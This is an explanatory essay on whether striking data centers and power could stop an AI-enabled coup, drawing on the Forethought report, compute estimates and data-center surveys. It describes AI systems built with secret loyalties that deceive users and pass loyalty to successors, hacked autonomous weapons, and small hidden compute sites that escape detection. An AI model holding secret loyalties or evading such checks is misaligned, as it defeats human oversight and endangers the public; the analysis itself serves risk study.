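# Can an AI-enabled seizure of power be stopped by striking its data centers and power supply?

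## What is the argument, and whom does it apply to?

An AI-enabled coup is an unlawful seizure of state power in which AI systems do the planning, hacking, propaganda, administration and eventually fighting that would otherwise need many human supporters. A common objection is that opponents could stop such a coup by occupying, disconnecting or bombing the data centers it relies on. The most capable AI systems run on computers that fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity, and these buildings cannot be hidden or moved. Whether attacking them would work depends on who is seizing power, what they need the computers for and who opposes them.

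### How AI systems run

"Compute" means the chips that train and run AI systems, and computing time on those chips. Most are accelerators, which are specialised for AI calculations; Nvidia's GPUs are the best known. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers. A campus is a group of data center buildings on one site that share power and network connections.

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, which is stored as a file of numbers called the model weights. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Every answer uses some compute, so an organisation with more chips can run more copies at once. An agent is a running copy that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. For example, it might write a program, test it and fix the errors. An "AI workforce" is a very large number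 of agents working at the same time.

Someone can copy the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) onto a few disks and carry them out of a building, but the model can't run without enough chips, which are hard to copy. Opponents trying to stop an AI system therefore gain more by targeting its chips, electricity or network link than by deleting weights that may exist elsewhere. Some drones and robots complicate this because they carry a small computer and can act without a data center.

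### The case that such a coup could happen

Most discussion starts from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, cyber offence and strategic planning, which they said in April 2025 was far beyond the systems of the day. They think three things would make coups easier if such AI existed.

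One way AI could enable a seizure of power is by being loyal to a single leader. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse orders. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. If AI systems do these jobs and follow the leader's instructions, the leader no longer needs people who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen without a plot. In one of their scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers, and the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority.

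Another is secret loyalty, in which an AI company's leader has systems built that appear to serve their users while working for him. The authors thought this was very hard to do unnoticed in 2025, but it gets easier once AI systems do most of the company's research, since few humans would then see the work. Secretly loyal systems could also build the same loyalty into their successors, which the government and the army could eventually use.

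The remaining factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Training costs keep rising, governments may merge projects for security reasons, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull well ahead of its rivals. Companies also use their models internally for months before release. A few executives or officials could end up with AI that is better at hacking, weapons design and strategic advice than anything others have.

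Davidson and colleagues describe four ways of turning these conditions into armed force. The armed forces may adopt autonomous weapons with a flawed command structure that lets one person order them to act against the government. The weapons may have secret loyalties to someone outside the chain of command. A group with far better cyber capabilities than everyone else may hack the weapons, disabling some and taking over others. These three routes require a military that has already deployed autonomous systems widely. In the fourth, which does not, AI designs new weapons and runs the factories that make them, quickly and with so few people involved that nobody raises the alarm. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Davidson compared this last route to earlier technologies that let groups gain a great deal of power, such as the longbow, the nuclear bomb and the machinery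 of the Industrial Revolution.

AI could also help someone seize power by older methods. A president might use it to win elections by large margins, find legal loopholes and replace reluctant civil servants, until no check on the office remains. Political scientists call the end of that process an executive coup.

### The objection, premise by premise

The objection about data centers challenges the scenarios' assumption that the AI keeps running, without directly disputing the rest. The full argument needs five premises.

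1. *The power seeker's advantage depends on running AI during the attempt.* Suppose instead that the AI has already done its part: it has designed drones that now sit in a warehouse, or planted hidden loyalties in weapons that the army has since bought. Stopping the data centers at that point removes the designer and leaves the weapons.

2. *Running the AI takes large sites.* If a few racks in an office basement would do, or the chips inside the drones themselves, opponents have either no target or far too many.

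3. *The sites are fixed, known and dependent on outside power.* This bundles several claims that can fail separately. A campus with its own power plant can ride out a cutoff from the grid, though a missile can still reach it. A guarded or buried site leaves fewer opponents who are strong enough to attack it. A site that nobody has identified is safe from everyone.

4. *Someone opposed to the power seeker has the means and the will to stop the sites.* Without such a person the vulnerability is only theoretical. The laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the first atomic bomb was a fixed site too, and Germany had no way to reach it. Armed forces do attack data centers: Iran targeted two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. But that was a state acting against sites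 in another country, and a coup may leave the opposition with no air force.

5. *That person can act in time.* If the strike comes late, it falls on a government that already controls the courts, the police and the broadcasters, and that can rebuild and retaliate. A late strike could still matter. A ruler who has replaced his officials and soldiers with AI needs the data centers for as long as he rules, so this kind of regime may stay exposed in a way that ordinary dictatorships are not.

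If all five hold, the power seeker loses the AI partway through and probably fails. The argument also has a deterrent version, in which a sensible power seeker foresees this and never starts. That version requires less to be true of the world, but the power seeker has to believe that the sites would go down. Someone overconfident, or badly advised by his own AI, could go ahead anyway and do a lot of damage before losing.

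For the argument to hold, stopping the computers must also hurt the power seeker more than it hurts everyone else. If the loyal part of the army plans its operations with the same models, running in the same data centers, a shutdown takes those models away from both sides. Davidson and colleagues worry about this kind of dependence when a single AI project supplies the whole government, although their concern is secret loyalties and shared software flaws.

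The argument that data centers make such a coup *impossible* fails if any one of its premises is false. The weaker claim, that they make it less likely, can hold even if the premises are quite doubtful. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He reached it by multiplying the chances that a company leader would do something so egregious, that the world would not have put checks in place by then, and that the technical side would work. He did not include the chance that the computers would stay on. If opponents had an even chance of stopping the computers in time, and if stopping them would defeat the coup, 10% would become 5%, which is a large reduction but still a frightening risk.

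### Who has made the objection

The objection appears mostly in comments and analogies, and nobody seems to have argued it at length against the Forethought report. The closest to a direct statement is a reader's comment on a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. The reader wrote, in a discussion of whether well-meaning people might stage a coup to prevent a worse one, that "seizing power without supply chain and power disruptions seems hard". The reader added that if the power seeker's AI could keep running on less electricity, so could the adversaries' AI, and the coup would not bring lasting control.

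That second point is clever because it tries to show that a power seeker couldn't escape the strikes by moving to small computers. But it only works if the adversaries have models as good as the power seeker's, which exclusive access would prevent. Even equal models might not be enough. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that opponents could use their own AI against a coup, Davidson answered that they could not install it on the military's robots, because the government controls that infrastructure.

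The argument has analogies in two neighbouring debates. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the proposal that rival states deter each other from racing to dominant AI by threatening to sabotage AI projects. People who worry about AI systems escaping human control have suggested keeping the hardware in a limited number of known places, so that inspectors could visit each one. Both proposals depend on the machines being easy to find and hard to move, which might well be true of a coup plotter's machines too. Neither proposal covers who would stop a coup. MAIM relies on a foreign government with an intact military, but in a coup the job might have to fall to a judge, a utility company or a divided army.

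In their report, Davidson and colleagues neither answer the objection nor discuss striking data centers or cutting their power. Their closest proposal is a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, not data centers, hard-coded so that it does not depend on the AI behaving well. They also want outsiders to know who is using AI, for what and with how much compute, and they want more people to sign off on projects that use a lot of it. Those measures would help an opponent find out in time that something was wrong. On AXRP, sabotage came up only as something AI company employees might do to a training run, by slipping in code that makes a model refuse to help with coups. Davidson was nervous about that because it closely resembles planting a secret loyalty, and he preferred whistleblowing.

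This shouldn't be read as a concession, because the paper is mainly about how someone could gain control of AI and of armed force, and how to prevent that early. Its scenarios include some of the replies a defender would give, such as weapons already in the field when the coup begins.

### Four kinds of power seeker

The objection is much stronger against some people than others. Davidson and colleagues name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup. An outside group with no official position and no data centers of its own is a fourth case.

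When a head of state is the one seizing power, it is hard to find an opponent with both the means and the will to strike. The soldiers and police best able to shut down a data center by force take orders from his government. Some might refuse him, but attacking facilities that the president says he is lawfully using would itself look like a coup. Filan raised this difficulty about resisting robot soldiers that are arguably following a lawful commander. An executive coup can also take years, and there may be no single day when everyone agrees that it is time to act. Nor does a president necessarily need highly capable AI at the critical moment. Davidson described a version in which the president openly insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and wins that political fight without help from a superhuman strategist. The argument assumes that he must run AI at scale during the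 attempt, but in this version he needs only whatever computing the robots use.

The objection has more force early on, while private companies still own the computers and a president would have to take control of them. Even then, its force is doubtful in countries where the head of state already faces almost no checks. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very large risk of this kind of takeover. In such a country, the only remaining opponent with the power to act may be a foreign government, which would risk a war by doing so.

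A general who attempts a coup starts with troops but usually without the computers, which belong to companies or to other parts of the state. Plenty of people have the means and the will to stop him, including the head of state and the units that have not joined. But he may not need AI for long, and he may finish before anyone can react. In one scenario in the report, a handful of officers with access to advanced cyber tools hack the AI adviser that most of the military relies on and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. That might take only a few hours of computing, and shutting down the data centers the next morning would not restore the old government.

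**The leader of an AI company.** The objection applies best to this case. The company's power comes from its data centers, and the state has the police, the army and legal authority over the electricity supply. In another of the report's scenarios, a company builds a huge industrial base of factories and robots, the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, and the chief executive responds by manufacturing an army of tiny drones. That government could have sent police to the data centers. It is unclear whether it would have done so soon enough, because antitrust cases take years and officials are slow to treat a successful company as an armed threat. Davidson and colleagues also point out that leaders might conceal how capable their systems are.

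The objection is weaker still if the army has bought weapons that secretly obey the company's leader. The AI he relies on would then run on the army's own equipment, and some of the forces sent to seize the company's sites might be under his control. But Davidson doubted that a general-purpose model would ever control drones directly, so the company's AI would have to pass its loyalty on through hundreds of specialised systems while military reviewers looked for flaws. He thought this might be impossible.

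An outside group, such as terrorists, criminals or a faction with stolen model weights, would have to rent computing or make do with small machines. If it rents, the provider can cut it off once it notices what the group is doing. If it uses its own machines, the premise about large sites fails and opponents have little to strike. But a group confined to small machines gives up most of the advantage that made an AI-enabled coup plausible. The hacking route, for instance, requires cyber capabilities far ahead of everyone else's, and a group running a copied model on modest hardware would face defenders with the same model or a newer one, and far more chips to run it on.

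## What would a power seeker need AI computing for, and how much?

Small machines would be enough for some jobs but not others. Drafting speeches for a politician takes very little computing, while running a country's tax offices, courts and police with AI would take a great deal. A shutdown would also undo some jobs more than others. A finished weapon design would still exist, but a system that reads everyone's messages would stop immediately.

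### What would outlast a shutdown?

**AI research and training.** OpenAI uses more computing to develop better AI than to run it for customers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that in 2025 OpenAI had computing equal to about 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia accelerator. About 44% of that ran finished models, which leaves some 600,000 H100-equivalents for training and experiments. AI agents now do part of the research too. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems' scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

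A power seeker who lost every data center could still use the model weights his research had produced if he found enough chips elsewhere, but the lost time could matter a lot. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. If progress is that fast, a power seeker whose computers are off for a few months could fall far behind rivals who kept theirs running.

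A hidden loyalty in an army's AI model can last longer than a lead in AI, but only if the army runs the model on its own machines. If the army's software sends each request to the developer's data centers, a strike that disables those data centers stops the model for everyone, including the person it secretly serves.

**Weapons design.** Davidson and colleagues expect that a single AI project could put more thinking into military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. The resulting designs are files, so they are easy to keep. But factories run by AI would stop if the data centers were destroyed, unless their robots could run on their own computers or people took over. An attack halfway through production would therefore leave the power seeker with whatever weapons he had already built.

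A small force might be enough. Davidson and colleagues list past coups that needed very few troops because the rest of the army stood aside: 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

**Planning.** An AI that advises one person on strategy needs little computing, even if it runs many copies of itself to compare plans. Its written plans would survive a shutdown, but they would go out of date as soon as opponents reacted, and the power seeker would want the adviser most during the crisis.

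Even a national persuasion campaign would take little computing. Based on figures explained below, an up-to-date accelerator can write roughly 5,900 tokens a second when requests are short (tokens are the pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word, that language models read and write). Writing a different 1,000-token letter to each of 50 million voters would take 50 billion tokens, which about a hundred accelerators could produce in a day. The letters might not change many votes, but if they did, switching off the computers afterwards wouldn't change the result of the election.

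**Cyber operations.** Some results of hacking last without further computing. Knowledge of a software flaw stays useful until somebody fixes the flaw, and a weapon that hackers have disabled stays disabled until somebody repairs it. But steering hacked weapons takes ongoing computing. In one scenario Davidson and colleagues describe, a head of state uses AI to attack his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. He no longer needs the hacking once he has those powers.

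**Surveillance and administration.** A shutdown does the most damage to the power seeker here. Lists of opponents that AI had already compiled would survive, and earlier arrests would stand, but surveillance would stop, as would the processing of taxes, permits and court cases. Davidson and colleagues think a new regime could withstand strikes and civil disobedience by giving the strikers' jobs to AI. If the AI stopped, the regime would need those people again, and they would probably realize it.

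**Direct control of weapons.** Whether controlling weapons requires a data center depends on where the software runs. If a data center steers drones by radio, cutting its power ends that control, but drones that carry their own computers keep flying.

Designing a weapon takes a certain total amount of computing, so half as many chips take roughly twice as long. A company's leader whom nobody suspects could spread the work over years, using a modest share of his machines, and from outside it would look like ordinary business. His main reason to hurry would be that rivals might catch up. Work that must be done in real time, such as surveillance, can't be spread out this way. If watching a whole population takes 50,000 accelerators, then 25,000 can watch only about half of it.

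### How many accelerators would 100,000 AI workers need?

Suppose a power seeker wants 100,000 AI workers, each able to do a skilled person's desk work at human speed. This illustrative number is about ten times the combined staff of the leading AI laboratories, which Epoch AI estimates at around 10,000, and much smaller than the civil service of a large country.

The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, the number of simple sums on decimal numbers that a machine does in a second. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ of them (a 2 followed by fifteen zeros); the exact rating is 1,979 trillion at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Real programs never reach the rating, and Davidson and colleagues assume that chips achieve 40% of it. One accelerator then delivers

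2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

The computing needed for one worker is based on researcher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the human brain does between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and on the assumption that AI will match people with the same amount of computing. At the low end, 100,000 workers need 10⁵ × 10¹³ = 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per accelerator, that takes 1,250 accelerators. If each one draws about 1.5 kW, including its share of the cooling, the total is just under 2 MW. The other rows are calculated the same way.

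| Computing per worker | Accelerators per worker | Accelerators for 100,000 workers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 0.0125 | 1,250 | about 2 MW |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.25 | 125,000 | about 190 MW |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 125 | 12.5 million | about 19 GW |

These amounts scale in proportion to the number of AI workers, so 1,000 hackers and strategists need a hundredth as much, and a million officials need ten times as much.

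AI workers can also run all day, every day. A year has 8,760 hours, and the average American works about 1,800 of them, so 100,000 AI workers would put in the hours of nearly 490,000 employees. Someone who wanted only the output of 100,000 employees would need about a fifth as much hardware. Davidson and colleagues point out that an AI thinking ten times faster than a person, around the clock, would do 30 working days of thinking in a day, but each such worker would take ten times the computing.

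**At the low end, the objection is weak.** Nvidia sells its large systems in racks of 72 accelerators, so 1,250 accelerators would fill about 17 racks. These would fit in one room of an ordinary commercial data center, and the power seeker could divide them among several buildings. Opponents would have to find the racks before striking them, and the objection's premise that running the AI takes large sites would be false.

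The objection is very strong at the high end, but for now it is hardly needed, because nobody could run a workforce of 12.5 million accelerators today. In May 2026 Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The workforce would need about seven times as many, and many times the power of any existing campus. It may become feasible, since Davidson and colleagues use a projection that the largest AI company will have around 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, and 12.5 million would be an eighth of those. A leader of that company who used that eighth against the state would be relying on publicly known sites that he couldn't replace.

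The middle row is harder to judge. A site that draws 190 MW is big enough for the authorities and the power company to know about it, but there would be other large data centers, and the opponents would have to know which one to attack.

Davidson and colleagues consider the low end more plausible than the high end, which weakens the objection. They point to the recent progress of AI and say developers will probably keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing, especially once AI helps them look. AI can also learn from far more data than a person meets in a lifetime, and a smaller model trained on more data tends to do as well as a bigger one trained on less. A company can also send easy requests to small models and save the large ones for hard problems.

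### Why the brain is a poor yardstick

The highest estimate of the brain's computing power is 10,000 times the lowest. Brain cells don't do arithmetic the way chips do, so any figure depends on how much of a cell's activity counts as computing. Epoch AI also describes the number as hard to pin down.

Even if we knew exactly how much computing the brain does, we wouldn't know how much AI needs to do the same job. Today's models need far less effort than a person for some tasks, such as translation, and can't do others however much computing they use. When Epoch AI applied the brain method to OpenAI's machines, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per person, it got the equivalent of about 100,000 workers. Its preferred method, which counts the text that models produce, gave 7 million. Epoch AI calls this a 500-fold gap, but the two estimates differ by about 70-fold, which is still enough to change the site a given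 workforce needs from very large to fairly small.

The hardware side of the calculation is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips reach only 5% to 30% of their rated speed when running models, less than the 40% assumed in the table. At 10%, every accelerator and power figure in the table would be four times as large. Chips fall short of their rated speed partly because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when producing text. A FLOP/s rating doesn't account for this, so two chips with the same rating can run models at quite different speeds.

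### What do running models actually use?

Computing needs can also be estimated from existing models instead of from the brain. Epoch AI did this in 2025 for GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. It put OpenAI's capacity for running models at about 480,000 H100-equivalents, producing roughly 19 trillion tokens a day, and then estimated how many tokens make up one person's working day.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many AI workers OpenAI had the hardware to run. The first was based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run 80 million workers. The second was based on software tasks that METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had timed people doing. GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day, so OpenAI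 could run 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

If 480,000 accelerators run 7 million workers, then 100,000 workers need about 7,000 accelerators. Epoch AI counted eight-hour days, so a workforce that works around the clock, like the one in the table, needs three times as many, or about 21,000 accelerators drawing 31 MW. The interval spans about 500 to 360,000 accelerators.

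The amount of computing needed can also be estimated from the speed of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast Nvidia's newer accelerators could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. It uses a mathematical model, adjusted to fit 111 real test runs of a closely related AI model, an adjustment that cut the estimate by more than a third. By this estimate, a rack of 72 accelerators would produce about 400,000 tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The 3.4 million accelerators of this type that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 would together produce 20 billion tokens a second, or about 5,900 each.

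Agents need more computing than that, because they carry a long record of what they have read and done. Each accelerator's output falls to about 1,800 tokens a second with 25,000 tokens of input per request, and to about 150 with 128,000, which is one-fortieth of its output with short requests.

If 100,000 agents each wrote continuously at 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI assumed users would accept, they would produce 3.5 million tokens a second. That would take about 2,000 accelerators at the medium length and 24,000 at the longest. At 2 kW each, which allows for the higher power use of newer chips, the accelerators would draw between 4 and 48 MW.

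An agent working at this pace writes about 3 million tokens a day. Some people already use similar amounts. Epoch AI calculated that Meta's employees were each using the equivalent of about a million output tokens a day, and that a reported spending limit for some Apple engineers would buy 5 million to 25 million, depending on the model.

*Compute as People*, by the blogger Milkweed, gives a rougher estimate, based on the prices that companies charge for their models. On tasks that models can already do, an H100 does about an hour of expert work in half an hour. At that rate, doing the work of 100,000 people would take 50,000 accelerators and 75 MW of power.

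The central estimates range from about 2,000 to 50,000 accelerators, all between the low and middle rows of the table. This rough agreement is weak evidence, because the methods share some assumptions and Epoch AI's interval is very wide. With today's models, one medium-sized data center could probably run 100,000 agents.

Present-day agents can't be using anywhere near 125 accelerators each, the figure in the bottom row of the table. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At 125 accelerators each, those agents alone would need 3.75 million, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI thought Anthropic had significantly less capacity than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Anthropic has surely added chips since, but its agents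 share them with paying customers and training runs. At 1.25 accelerators each, the agents would need 37,500, which is believable, and at the table's low end they would need fewer than 400. The number of agents doesn't show which of these two lower estimates is closer.

Anthropic's figure also doesn't mean that the company has 30,000 extra employees. The company said its AI model, Claude, leads 26% of its AI research and development and doesn't work fully autonomously in any area it measured. The agents in a coup would have to do much more without supervision, and the estimates above don't include any extra computing this would take.

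### Would a better AI need more computing?

Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that is better than top human experts, and token counts from 2025 or 2026 can't show how much computing it would need. It might well use more computing per worker, because models often do better when they spend longer on a problem. Davidson and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1, whose score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from around 20% to around 80% with more computing per question. They also note that a power seeker might prefer a smaller number of more expensive and powerful systems to a very large number of human-equivalent ones. Someone with a large data center would therefore probably use all of it, even if a small one could run 100,000 ordinary agents.

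However, any fixed level of ability takes less and less computing. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given standard falls about threefold a year, and Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to catch up quickly with today's best. A workforce that needs 30 MW now might need much less in a few years. If the power seeker's job takes only a fixed level of ability, such as reading intercepted messages, the objection gets weaker every year.

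Lower computing needs help the power seeker's opponents too, as the reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter pointed out. If an AI worker needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents could run about 136 million of them, more than a thousand for each one in the power seeker's 2 MW room. The larger number of workers helps only if the company's models are nearly as good as his.

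## How large, concentrated and grid-dependent are AI data centers?

With today's models, running 100,000 ordinary agents would probably take between 4 and 75 MW of power. The largest AI campuses can now draw more than 1,000 MW, and they are easy to find and depend heavily on outside supplies, as the objection requires. It is much less safe to assume this of a 50 MW site, which might be all that the power seeker needs.

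### What a campus consists of

A rack of AI accelerators can draw more than 100 kW, compared with 5 to 15 kW for a rack of ordinary servers, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute. Nearly all of that power becomes heat. Air can't remove it fast enough, so pumps push liquid through the racks, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release the heat. Vogt and Kollars count more than ten thousand data centers worldwide, but most would need major rebuilding before they could house this equipment.

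Electricity reaches the campus on high-voltage lines and passes through a substation, where large transformers lower the voltage. If the supply fails, batteries power the computers until the diesel generators start. Operators often buy enough generators to cover a site's peak demand, but the largest sites increasingly have much less backup capacity, according to Epoch AI's data center *Methodology*. In a blackout, these sites can run only part of their equipment, and only while their fuel lasts. Some campuses have their own gas turbines, often so that they can open sooner, but even these almost always connect to the public grid eventually.

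A campus also depends on outsiders for water, fibre connections and technicians to replace failed parts. Vogt and Kollars write that some larger data centers use up to 5 million gallons (19 million litres) of water a day for cooling. Fibre lines carry requests in and answers out, and a campus that lost them could perhaps finish a training run but couldn't direct agents working elsewhere.

Published data center sizes usually refer to IT power, the most that the computing equipment can draw. The whole site needs 20% to 50% more, mainly for cooling. Vogt and Kollars put a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at 150,000 MW, a widely available figure that must be a mistake for about 150 MW. It is nearly ten times the combined IT power of all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 GPUs, or roughly 110 MW per 100,000.

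### Why a campus is hard to hide

Epoch AI finds campuses with news reports, building permits, company statements and commercial satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked at images of the county, noticed a large area of recently cleared land and recognised the building design from an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. Cooling equipment, generators and a substation make an AI data center look different from a warehouse. In the United States the operator normally needs an air quality permit for the generators, and many local governments put the permit documents online.

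The researchers can also estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment. They expect their estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) cites moving cooling fans and cars parked outside as part of the evidence that a new building in Inner Mongolia had started operating. Intelligence services have better satellites and other sources, so a government with one should have no trouble finding a large campus.

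Epoch AI says it misses many data centers under 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of computing power. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet they can house tens of thousands of its Trainium accelerators, which might be enough to run the 100,000 agents. A power seeker could therefore use a building that no outside researcher has listed, although the power company and the owner's staff would know about it.

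AI companies rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and outsiders often can't tell which AI company is using a given data center because the arrangements are secret. Opponents of a seizure of power might therefore not know which sites to shut down.

### The largest sites

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Centers* listed these as the five largest AI data centers by power. All are in the United States.

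| Site | Companies using it | IT power | Computing, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

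The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. These rankings go out of date quickly. At the start of the same month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, the same figure as in September. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Since mid-2024, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months. The record for computing has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

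One of these campuses could run far more AI workers than a government office needs. The highest central estimate for 100,000 AI workers was 50,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 has nearly 30 times that much computing power. Huawei's Horinger site, with 170 MW and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, would also be enough, although it has only about an eighteenth of Colossus 2's computing power.

### Who holds the world's AI computing?

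The five campuses in the table have 28% of the IT power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold about 45% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. If computing is roughly proportional to power, the five campuses have about an eighth of the world total, with a range of 8% to 22%. Colossus 2 alone has about 4%.

Epoch AI doesn't say how much of the other 55% is in large campuses it has missed and how much is in ordinary cloud regions, which are groups of data centers that a cloud company uses to serve one part of the world. A good deal of it must be in cloud regions. Google, for example, says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business.

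Ownership is far more concentrated than the sites are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at 10% to 15% of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. Its guess is that the five best-supplied AI developers together used less than half. So even if one of these companies tried to seize power, others would control most of the world's AI computing.

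The United States has by far the most large sites on Epoch AI's list, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia, but Epoch AI has also searched harder there than elsewhere. *Compute Power by Geography*, an unsigned web page from Visuals for Humans, puts the American share of computing power at 77.6% and the Chinese share at 10.8%. The page uses an older Epoch AI database, stops in 2025, and covers only the 482 of 786 clusters whose location and performance Epoch AI had confirmed, so the Chinese share in particular could be far off.

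China's computing may also be less concentrated. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), an analysis for an Estonian defence institute, reports that China had 633 large data centers and 60 "intelligent computing centres" in 2023. Many of the 633 probably do ordinary work such as storing files, so that figure is a poor guide to how many sites an opponent of a Chinese ruler would have to shut down.

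### The University of Maryland and Sandia paper

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, June 2026) compares AI data centers to airfields, because both are fixed places from which a country uses a capability, and a rival can list them and plan to attack them. Timothy Clancy works at the University of Maryland and Asmeret Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US government's nuclear weapons programme.

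Clancy and Naugle use a causal loop diagram, in which arrows join things that affect one another. For instance, a country that wants more AI needs more accelerators, electricity and water. If one of them runs short, the country invests in more, but the new supply arrives after a delay, and growth stalls if the delay is too long. The diagram also includes a rival country. Each country tries to remove its own shortages and worsen the other's through military force, cyber attacks, economic pressure or encouraging local opposition to new data centers. The diagram shows only the direction of these effects. Clancy and Naugle haven't yet turned it into a simulation with numbers, and they call their measures notional.

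They also estimate the power and water needs of eleven real sites, ten American and one Chinese. They began with 19 projects on Epoch AI's list and dropped those with missing figures. The remaining sites ranged from 189 MW at Google's Omaha campus to 751 MW at New Carlisle. For New Carlisle, they multiplied 751 MW by 1.14 to cover overheads such as cooling, which gave 856 MW, and by 0.61 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, which gave 458,110 litres. Their table states no time period for the water, but the formula implies litres per hour at full power.

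Several problems make these estimates rough:

- The authors apply the same overhead and water factors to every site, whatever its climate or cooling system.
- They appear to count some overheads twice. Their starting figure for Abilene, 295 MW, matches two buildings at 147 MW each, and Epoch AI's 147 MW already includes cooling.
- They credit each H100 with 4 petaFLOPS (4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s). Epoch AI's H100-equivalents use half of that, because Nvidia's higher rating applies only to calculations that can skip many of the numbers. The paper's totals for computing are therefore about twice as high as they should be.
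- They work out floor space as if every site held H100s, but New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

The data are also out of date. The eleven sites together had the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, but by November the five largest campuses alone had nearly 5 million. The list includes only one Chinese site, which is too few to compare the two countries.

For coups, the paper's main assumption matters more than its arithmetic. Clancy and Naugle measure a country's AI power largely by its total computing, so each lost site weakens the country in proportion to the site's size. This makes sense for two states racing each other, but it fits poorly if a power seeker needs only enough computing to run a certain number of agents, because he could lose several sites before falling below that amount.

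### How long would a replacement take?

Companies have built some campuses unusually fast. Colossus 2 had no working accelerators in September 2025 and the equivalent of 280,000 H100s in mid-October, about eight months after it first appeared in Epoch AI's records. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that the sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. The buildings at Horinger have taken about two years each, counting from the start of the outer shell.

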